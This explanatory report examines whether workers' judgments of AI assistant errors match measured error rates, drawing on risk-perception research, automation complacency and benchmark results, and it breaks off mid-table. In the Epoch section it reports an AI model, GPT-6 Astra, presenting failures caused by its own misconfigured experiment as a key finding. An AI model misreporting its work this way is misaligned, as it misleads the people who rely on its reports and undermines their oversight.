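# How Workers Judge the Errors of AI Assistants, and Whether Their Judgments Match Measured Error Rates

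## What it means for workers' ratings to match error rates

An AI assistant at work is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and returns a draft, a summary, an answer or code. Most run on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible new text. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recurring survey of US employees, found that as of August 2026, 53% used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of Gallup's polling, the most common use was writing and editing, named by 51% of AI users, followed by search or research at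 49%, general help with problems at 39% and coding at 16%.

AI assistants make mistakes such as dropping an important condition from a summary, taking a figure from the wrong column, or citing a nonexistent ruling in a legal memo. The last is a hallucination, meaning invented content presented as fact. Workers form their own views of how often such mistakes happen, and those views affect how closely they read the next draft. It is less clear how well these views match the error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong by a stated standard. Few users know that rate. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong."

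### Correctness, stability and harm

Workplace surveys tend to ask about three different things: output quality, technical reliability and harm from incorrect output. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of staff who were trying out Copilot at the Fraunhofer Society, a large German research organisation. The survey had one item on each topic. The quality item covered the correctness, completeness and overall quality of the content, and the reliability item covered whether the software ran stably and without faults. Staff answered each item on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (+3).

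A program that never crashes can still return wrong answers, so a high score for technical reliability is no evidence that the content is correct. The Fraunhofer item does not fully separate the two, because its wording was "stable and error-free functioning", and some staff may have been thinking of errors in content. The harm item is also ambiguous. Schmidt and colleagues describe it in one place as the extent of potential harm and in another as its frequency, which can be very different.

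None of the three items captures consistency, which is whether the assistant answers equally well when someone repeats or rewords a question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the repetition part by running each task several times. If a share *p* of the runs succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two assistants both answer 80% of questions correctly. One gets the same 80 questions out of 100 right on every run, so its consistency is 1. The other gets each question right on four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. A worker can learn which questions to keep away from the first assistant, but can learn only the average accuracy of the second. Testing for consistency takes little effort. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated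 firms, recommends running the same input three times and checking whether the cited passages exist.

An error rate needs a unit. If a report contains 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that the report contains at least one error is 33%. Two workers can therefore both be right when one puts the error rate at one in fifty and the other at one in three, if the first counts claims and the second counts reports.

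### From errors made to errors that get through

Verification is any step a person takes to check whether an output is correct before using it. Some respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* search Google for reputable sources that agree with the answer. Others open the links the assistant provides, or read the text and look up only what seems off.

These steps differ in what they can find. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how workers hand over tasks, the chance of catching an error depends on effort. A light check finds conspicuous errors, while a deeper one requires recomputing the result, comparing outside sources or asking an expert. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, which examines New York's court rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission,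 such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up the citation, but the only way to find the missing precedent is to do the research again, because nothing in the draft points to it.

A short formula connects these quantities. Let *N* be the number of outputs, *e* the error rate, *v* the share of outputs that the worker checks, and *c* the detection rate, which is the share of errors that the worker finds in the outputs checked. If the worker corrects every error found, the number of uncaught errors is

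*N* × *e* × (1 − *v* × *c*)

The product *v* × *c* is the chance that the worker both checks a wrong output and recognises the error. The table applies the formula to an invented case, in which a worker receives 200 outputs a month and the assistant improves between the first month and the second.

| Invented example | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 200 | none |
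| Error rate | 10% | 5% | −50% |
| Share checked | 70% | 35% | −50% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | none |
| Errors made | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| Errors caught | 8.4 | 2.1 | −75% |
| Errors uncaught | 11.6 | 7.9 | −32% |

As the assistant improves, the worker checks its output less carefully, which seems reasonable. The errors the worker notices fall by 75%, but the errors the worker misses fall by only 32%. A worker who judges the assistant by the errors they notice will therefore report a much larger improvement than the people receiving the work will see.

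The worker's conclusion also depends on how they calculate the error rate in their head. Dividing the errors caught by all 200 outputs gives an apparent rate of 4.2% in the first month and about 1% in the second, roughly a fourfold improvement. Dividing by only the outputs checked gives 6% and then 3%. The true rate did halve, but both figures are too low because the worker misses four in ten errors even in the outputs they check.

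### When checks do not fall evenly

The formula assumes that workers check right and wrong outputs at the same rate. If they do not, *v* should be replaced by *r*, the share of *wrong* outputs that the worker checks. In the first month the worker checks 140 outputs. If the worker is good at spotting suspicious outputs and checks 18 of the 20 wrong ones, *r* is 90%, the worker catches 10.8 errors and 9.2 get through. If the errors are mostly in plausible drafts that arouse no suspicion, the same 140 checks might include only 10 of the wrong outputs, and 14 errors get through. Suppose that in the second month the worker's 70 checks include 7 of the 10 wrong outputs. Compared with the first month when *r* was 90%, errors caught fall by 61% and uncaught errors by 37%, so the worker's impression still overstates the improvement, but by less than before.

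*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on automatic signals for choosing which AI answers to review, gives the corresponding error rate for outputs that nobody checks as *e* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *v*). If checks are spread evenly, this equals the overall rate, 10% in the first month. It falls to 3.3% if workers are good at picking out the outputs likely to be wrong, and rises to 16.7% if their checks are misdirected.

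Interviews and written answers partly explain how people choose what to check. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, checked more when a wrong answer would matter or when the answer seemed illogical, and they often skipped simple facts and things of no personal importance. Checking whatever seems illogical should raise *r*. Checking by importance may not, since important outputs are no more likely to be wrong than trivial ones, but the errors it misses tend to be less serious. The study also attributed most failures to check to a lack of knowledge of the subject, which makes errors harder to notice.

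Checking less as a tool improves can be sensible. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns. A worker who knows the error rate keeps looking until another minute of search is expected to save less than a minute. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and cleaning up after an uncaught one takes 600, the worker should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%, whatever the assistant's error rate. The worker checks each draft for about 12 minutes if the error rate is 10% and about 9 if it is 5%, and the same share of drafts goes out wrong. A better assistant therefore only saves time, until its errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

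The result applies to an idealised worker, and Lijo reports that it holds only roughly, or fails, under other assumptions about how the search proceeds. Under all of these assumptions, though, a worker who underrates the error rate never checks more, or lets fewer errors through, than one who judges it correctly. In the basic model, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, and still checks a little, lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer instead of a person. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test doesn't show whether people respond as strongly to a stated error rate.

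### Level, order and change

Workers' ratings can match error rates in level, order or change, and may match in one way but not another. They match in level if workers correctly estimate the share of outputs that are wrong, for example 5% when the assistant gets 5% wrong. They match in order if workers give higher ratings to tasks or tools with fewer errors, for example to meeting summaries over spreadsheet formulas when the summaries are more accurate. They match in change if ratings rise when the error rate falls, and vice versa.

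*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See written with autopilots and process control in mind, distinguishes several ways in which a person's trust can match a machine's capability. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability; it is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Trust has functional specificity when it follows the particular function or mode rather than the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. An office worker with one general opinion of "the AI" lacks functional specificity, even if that opinion is accurate on average.

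Much survey evidence can't show whether workers overestimate or underestimate the level of error, because a mean score of +1 on an agreement scale can't be converted into an error rate such as 10%. Such scores can still show whether workers rank tasks correctly or notice an improvement. To test whether workers judge the level correctly, researchers need to ask them for a number, such as how many outputs in a hundred they believe are wrong, and compare it with a count of errors made on the same kind of work.

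Changes in ratings over time are hard to interpret because the product also changes. Schmidt and colleagues documented eight updates to Copilot during their survey, which ran from November 2024 to April 2025. A rise in ratings over those months could reflect a better model, more practised users or less careful checking. Only repeated measurement of errors could show whether the model had improved.

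### Calibration and discrimination

The ratings discussed so far are of an assistant in general, but a worker deciding what to check has to judge each output. Both the calibration and the discrimination of these judgments matter. Workers are well calibrated if, for example, the outputs they think are 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. They discriminate well if they are more confident in right outputs than in wrong ones.

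Take 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and three invented workers:

- Worker A gives every output an 80% chance of being right. A is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination whatever.
- Worker B gives 99% to each of the 80 right outputs and 85% to each of the 20 wrong ones. B separates them perfectly and is badly calibrated, with far too much confidence in the wrong ones.
- Worker C gives 90% to 60 outputs, of which 54 are right, and 65% to the other 40, of which 26 are right. C is calibrated and discriminates moderately well.

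Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use standard measures of calibration and discrimination. For calibration, they use expected calibration error. They group the judgments by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that is right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A and C score zero, which is perfect, and B is off by about 18 percentage points. For discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A scores 0.5, C scores about 0.69 and B scores 1.

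The difference affects how many errors each worker checks. Suppose each has time to check 40 outputs. A has to choose at random and on average checks 8 of the 20 wrong ones. C checks the 40 doubtful outputs, which include 14 of the wrong ones. B checks all 20 wrong ones and could have stopped there. A worker who knows the right average knows how much to worry, but *r* rises with discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same point about the models' own confidence signals. It reports that a model with weak discrimination must discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

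### Overreliance

Overreliance is the behavior of accepting wrong output that the person could have rejected. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. A feeling such as trust may lead to that decision, but so may a deadline.

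An uncaught error is therefore not always a case of overreliance. Of the 11.6 uncaught errors in the first month of the example, 6 were in outputs that the worker never checked and 5.6 were in outputs that the worker checked without seeing the problem. The worker could not have detected some of these errors, and the formula does not show how many. A good overall result also does not prove that the user relied on the assistant appropriately. Someone who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will mostly be right, but will also accept every wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count this as appropriate reliance, because the user has not distinguished right advice from wrong.

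Laboratory studies can test for overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which participants answer alone before they see the advice, and only a switch from a right answer to wrong advice counts as overreliance. Office workers usually have no first answer, because they use the assistant so they don't have to write one. Workplace data can therefore show that errors went uncorrected, but seldom that the worker knew the right answer.

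### Why low perceived harm can be correct

Perceived harm is a worker's own judgment of how much damage wrong output has done or could do. Actual harm depends on the number of uncaught errors, the share of them that have any consequence, and the average size of that consequence. Suppose 200 marketing drafts have an error rate of 10% and are checked as in the first month above, leaving 11.6 uncaught errors. If 5% of those have a consequence, and each takes an hour to put right, the expected harm is 0.58 hours. With the same checking, 200 contract clauses with an error rate of 1% would have 1.16 uncaught errors. If half of those have a consequence, and each takes 100 hours to put right, the expected harm is 58 hours. The clauses have a tenth as many errors as the drafts but 100 times the expected harm.

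A worker can correctly say that the assistant is often wrong but does little harm. The errors may be trivial, the worker may catch most of them, or the worker may not use the assistant for anything important. At Fraunhofer the harm ratings were low in every group, which Schmidt and colleagues suggest could reflect either a basic trust that use stays under control or established checking routines. Effective routines would make the low ratings accurate, whereas with trust but no routines, more errors would go uncaught and staff would be less likely to hear about them. A survey that measures neither errors nor checking cannot show which explanation is right.

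Low ratings deserve the least weight where harm is rare but large. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, as benign and a few as catastrophic. If one uncaught error in a thousand is disastrous, a worker with 11.6 uncaught errors a month will meet a disaster about once every seven years, and can honestly report for years that nothing bad has happened. An employer with a thousand such workers should expect eleven or twelve disasters a month. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Lijo points out that an uncaught error often harms whoever receives the work. A survey of the people who sent the work will also miss that harm.

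## What research on risk and automation predicts

Psychologists were studying how people judge rare failures long before AI assistants existed. Some of their research on risk perception, automation, the search for rare targets and trust in algorithms suggests that workers will exaggerate an assistant's errors, and some suggests that they will hardly notice them.

### Judging how often things go wrong

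In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to compare causes of death in the United States. For each of 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes, participants said which cause killed more people and how many times more. The students picked the right cause in 71% of pairs and the league members in 77%. Both groups could generally tell which cause was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. They were much worse at estimating the ratio of deaths, and the median student's estimates were off by a factor of 22.5. Only 20% of the students thought stroke killed more people than all accidents combined, though it killed 85% more.

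In another experiment, two groups of students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. As a guide, one group was given the true figure for road deaths, 50,000, and the other the true figure for electrocutions, 1,000. The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the average estimate was 379 in one group and 88 in the other. Heart disease killed 738,000, and both groups put it below 26,000. The group given the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. A survey that gives workers an example of an error rate could shift their answers in the same way.

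The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through half a year's issues of a local newspaper and found that it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicide was 23% less common. Participants tended to overestimate the frequency of the causes of death that the newspaper covered most, and warning them about such biases did not help. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) agrees that the media favour dramatic deaths, but finds that the tendency to overestimate them, clear in Lichtenstein's 1978 data, does not reliably appear in later repetitions of the study.

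Lichtenstein and colleagues found that students judged how common English words are more accurately than how common causes of death are. The correlation between judged and true ratios, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.90 for words and 0.69 for causes of death. The researchers suggest that this is because people see far more text than deaths. Workers who use an assistant every day also see plenty of its output, but they see an error only if they recognise it.

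If workers judge the frequency of AI errors the way people judge the frequency of causes of death, they should be able to tell which of two tasks has the higher error rate when one rate is at least twice the other, but they would probably estimate the rates themselves poorly. They would probably overestimate how often very rare errors occur, and perhaps also memorable ones such as an invented court ruling, and underestimate common, dull errors such as a condition missing from a summary.

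### Dread, usefulness and liking

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two groups of qualities that shape how people perceive a risk, apart from how often harm occurs. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Lay people's ratings of risk followed dread most closely, whereas experts' ratings followed expected deaths. An AI office assistant is new, and its errors can take time to surface, but it inspires little dread in someone who chooses when to use it and can edit what it writes. Workers may therefore rate the harm from its errors as low, however many it makes, while still regarding AI in general as dangerous.

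People's judgments of risk also depend on how much they like the activity. Across many hazards, people who see large benefits tend to see small risks. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that actual risks and benefits are more likely to rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are risky and bring little benefit. Alhakami and Slovic had found in 1994 that people who liked an activity judged its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Finucane and colleagues attribute this to an "affect heuristic", in which people derive both judgments from an overall good or bad feeling. The 1994 data also fitted another explanation, that people subtract risk from benefit and report the net result on both scales.

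Two experiments tested the idea. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers correlated the participants' risk and benefit ratings. The correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risk or only benefit. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no information about benefits.

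The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. The average pattern still seems robust, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated the text experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

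For AI assistants, this implies that workers who save a lot of time will rate the harm from errors lower than equally exposed colleagues who save little, especially if they fill in the survey quickly. Staff at Fraunhofer may also have given low harm ratings because they liked Copilot. The prediction is hard to test with a survey because, unlike a safety record and an electricity supply, an assistant's accuracy and usefulness are linked. Drafts with fewer mistakes need less repair. When the same people rate usefulness and mistakes in US surveys, a negative correlation could come from accurate observation as easily as from liking.

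### Complacency with automation

The studies above concern what people believe about errors, but research on automation examines whether people notice them at all. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers had to catch any fault the system missed. The system missed a steady share of faults for some volunteers and alternated between long periods of high and low reliability for others. Volunteers with the steady system caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable system caught about four fifths. When monitoring the engines was their only task, volunteers caught nearly all the missed faults with either system.

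Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence of automation complacency, a failure to monitor a system closely enough because it usually works. Steadiness here means a constant failure rate over time, not consistency between repeated answers.

A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid instead of checking for themselves. They may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Both problems occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

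Lee and See use the word misuse for relying on automation where it fails, and disuse for rejecting it where it works. Complacency leads to misuse, and it should also make ratings too favourable. Someone busy with several other tasks will notice few of the errors made by an assistant with a steady error rate, so the assistant will seem better than it is. An assistant whose error rate varies may get a worse rating even if it makes no more errors in total, and that rating may be more accurate. The laboratory result applies only partly to workers, because the volunteers had to watch gauges for faults that might appear at any time, whereas a worker can decide when to read the draft on the screen.

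### Missing what is rare

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which is known as the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searching for rare targets typically raise fewer false alarms as well, which suggests that they need more evidence before reporting a target, and they also seem to give up sooner on pictures where they have found nothing.

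Suppose a worker who checks AI drafts misses errors at the same rates. If 10% of 1,000 drafts contain an error, the worker catches 84 errors and misses 16. If the assistant improves until only 1% of drafts contain one, the worker catches 7 and misses 3. Total errors fall tenfold and caught errors twelvefold, but uncaught errors fall only about fivefold. Unlike in the earlier example, the worker checks just as much after the assistant improves, so uncaught errors fall less than total errors entirely because the detection rate drops from 84% to 70%.

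Lijo's idealised worker also misses a larger fraction of errors as they become rarer, so a worker with a lower detection rate is not necessarily making a mistake.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Thirty of the 78 items were that rare. AI errors could follow the same pattern. Even if a tenth of an assistant's drafts contain some error, a particular kind, such as a reversed sign in a formula, might appear in only one draft in a thousand. A worker used to catching clumsy phrasing and wrong dates could easily miss it.

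The parallel with visual search is imperfect, because reading a contract is slower than scanning a picture and a wrong clause is harder to define than a hidden knife. Some laboratory misses also come from responding too fast, and people catch these if they can go back and correct their last answer, as office workers usually can. Planting known targets and telling searchers afterwards whether they found them reduces misses, but it helps little with other kinds of target. Workers whose employer planted wrong dates in drafts might therefore get better at catching wrong dates but not much better at catching other errors.

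Rarity can also have the opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people stretch a category as clear examples of it become scarce. Cox contrasts this with the prevalence effect and studies whether feedback decides which of the two occurs. A worker who no longer sees invented sources may start to count awkward phrasing as an error, so their rating of the assistant could stay the same while its error rate falls. The prevalence effect alone would make their rating rise faster than the improvement justified.

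### Seeing an algorithm err

A worker who does notice an error may react strongly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

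Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference in six experiments. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of songs' popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

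The two results are compatible if aversion depends on seeing mistakes. Participants in the appreciation experiments received advice from an algorithm but had not watched it fail, and Logg and colleagues describe the aversion findings as concerning people who have seen an algorithm err. How people learn about performance may matter too. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments that others had taken as evidence of a general preference for human doctors. Participants preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and they clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. A summary of past performance may therefore be more persuasive than watching the performance, in which each mistake is visible.

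Other differences depend on the task and the person. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that people readily let an algorithm choose their route but resist one in medicine or in tasks that seem subjective. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Workers can normally edit an AI draft, so they may forgive an assistant's errors more readily than participants forgave the statistical model's.

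Together, these findings suggest that new users will rate an AI assistant highly at first, then lower their ratings sharply after a conspicuous error, more than they would for a colleague who made the same error. The findings are weaker evidence of how many errors users think the assistant makes. The aversion experiments measured people's confidence in a tool and whether they chose to use it, and someone can stop trusting a tool while estimating its error rate correctly.

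### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a worker has received 200 drafts from an AI assistant, found it very useful and noticed two serious errors. Availability and algorithm aversion imply that the two errors will dominate the worker's judgment and make the assistant seem worse than it is. The affect heuristic implies that the errors will seem minor because the worker finds the assistant useful. Complacency and the prevalence effect imply that the worker has missed other errors and is therefore judging from an incomplete count.

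These influences could all operate at once. Workers become averse to an assistant after seeing it make an error, and they see fewer errors when they are complacent or when errors are rare. They could therefore rate a good assistant too favourably for months and then too harshly for a few weeks. Surveying each worker only once would mix people at different points in this cycle, and the average rating could look accurate even if very few workers had judged the assistant accurately.

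To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to control the AI's errors, for example by planting mistakes in its output, and change one influence at a time.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | How vivid the errors are, with their number fixed | Workers estimate more errors when the errors are vivid |
| Affect heuristic | What workers hear about time saved, with the drafts unchanged | Perceived harm falls as perceived usefulness rises |
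| Complacency | Workload, and whether the error rate is steady or changeable | Busy workers with a steady assistant catch fewest errors and rate it too highly |
| Prevalence effect | The error rate, with every draft checked | The detection rate falls as errors become rarer |
| Concept change | The error rate, with some borderline drafts the same throughout | Workers start to call the borderline drafts wrong |
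| Algorithm aversion | Whether workers believe an AI or a colleague made the same error | Confidence falls further for the AI |

Telling workers afterwards which errors they missed would be a further test. If they rated the assistant too favourably only because they had not seen the errors, an accurate count should correct their estimate of the error rate. If they did so because they liked the assistant, they should still rate the harm as low even when they know the count.

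Outside the laboratory, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record the errors in their drafts, the errors they noticed, and their ratings before and after each error. They would also need to track people who stop using the assistant. A survey of current users leaves out anyone who quit after a bad error, so the average rating can rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

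## Measured error rates and consistency on work tasks

Telling whether workers rate an AI assistant too generously requires a count of its errors. By late 2026 researchers and companies had published many such counts, with widely varying results. The best models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one test of simple tasks, while the best model scores 12% on one test of expert work. The tests differ in what the model has to do, what counts as one output, how strict the graders are and how serious a fault must be to count as an error.

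### One piece of work, several error rates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on the work of its own staff. Graders mark each output against a rubric of requirements they would also apply to an employee. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in October 2026 in which six models did 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a further round in November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested in that round met the employee standard on any task.

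Fable 5.2 therefore fell short on about 18% of the rubric and on 100% of the tasks. A worker who calls its drafts mostly right and a manager who would send them all back can both be correct. The 18% figure is more useful to someone who plans to revise the draft anyway, and the 100% figure is more useful to someone who hopes to hand over the whole job.

A rubric score can also hide how much damage a single mistake does. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the experiment's design.

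The error rate for AI-written medical notes depends greatly on whether it is counted per sentence or per note, and on how severe an error must be to count. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained invented material. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the inventions were spread randomly, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. Clinicians classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That averages one major invention for every five or six notes.

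The same clinicians found that the notes left out relevant material from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and that 286 of these omissions were major. Omissions were less likely to be major than inventions (17% against 44%), but were so much more common that they made up over three quarters of all major errors. A doctor who checks a note by reading it through can more easily notice inventions than omissions. The notes came from 18 combinations of prompts and methods, some much worse than others, and from models that are now old, so the averages are a poor guide to current products.

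The effect of severity is even clearer in news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a problem in 81% of the answers and a significant problem in 45%. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

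A reader could truthfully describe 20%, 45% or 81% of the same answers as faulty, depending on what counts as a fault. A worker who uses an assistant for research but never opens its links can't notice most of the sourcing problems, and might estimate a rate closest to 20%. These rates are averages across assistants, and Gemini did far worse than the others, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers. The companies have since replaced the underlying models, so the study is better evidence of how much the error rate depends on the threshold than of how often assistants get the news wrong today.

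### How strict the grader is

A measured error rate also depends on who measures it. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams that students take by chatting with an AI, collects evidence on how much human examiners disagree. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers grading identical exam papers gave marks dozens of points apart. More recently, Messer and colleagues found that 28 graders of programming work hardly agreed at all despite using the same rubric, and that individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. Training reduces such disagreement but does not eliminate it.

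In the clinical part of the MRCP, a British examination for hospital doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about 4% of pass-fail results. If graders of AI output differed as much, about 4% of their verdicts would depend on who did the grading. That would matter little for an assistant with a measured error rate of 50%, but at a rate of 5% it could account for most of the errors, or for most of an apparent improvement.

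Evaluators can also choose to be strict. Two of the Claude models in Epoch's November round fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee who analyses a data centre, but met the standard it expects of a contractor.

Each worker who rates an assistant applies their own standard. A rating that is higher than the measured accuracy may mean that the worker missed errors, or that the worker saw them and thought them acceptable. Researchers can tell these apart by asking workers and trained graders to mark each fault in the same outputs. If a worker lists the faults and still approves the draft, the disagreement is about standards rather than detection.

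### How often people get it wrong

Whether a 10% error rate is good or bad depends on how often a competent colleague makes errors in the same work, but few tests measure both rates. Asgari and colleagues found that better prompts and methods reduced the rate of major errors in their AI-written notes to below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people, but those studies covered different consultations and used different graders.

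The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared lawyers and AI products on identical legal tasks. On questions about the contents of a document, the best product scored about 95% and the lawyers about 70%. On redlining, which means marking up changes to a contract, the lawyers scored about 80% and the best product about 65%. The products tested are nearly two years old, and current ones would surely score differently. The results still show why workers' ratings are hard to judge, since a lawyer who trusts the assistant more than a colleague could be right about one legal task and wrong about another.

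The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with paid professionals on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, according to Scale Labs, a corporate research group that helps run the index. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the main measure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports shares of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the index's launch scored 2.5%.

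Fable 5's 84% failure rate is measured against a professional's work, which passes by definition. If a second freelancer of equal skill did every project, and evaluators always preferred one version to the other, they would prefer the first freelancer's version about half the time, giving the second an apparent failure rate of about 50%. Fable 5's rate is still much higher than that, but the gap is about 34 percentage points rather than 84.

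### Public questions, private questions and real work

AI systems score much higher on benchmarks of office work than on the Remote Labor Index, partly because the tasks come from different sources. Epoch AI notes in a comparison of such benchmarks that the index takes its tasks from real projects, whereas experts devise the tasks for GDPval, a widely used benchmark of office work. In a typical devised task, the AI receives two investigators' reports and some images and must produce a PDF report on an insurance claim. The instructions are clear and the materials are provided, which is often not true when a colleague requests work.

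Another reason is that anyone can study a public benchmark. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks for training and testing AI, publishes scores on the original public tasks alongside scores on an extended set that it keeps private. Both cover office work, and the extended set spans 44 occupations in nine sectors.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-back tasks | Difference |
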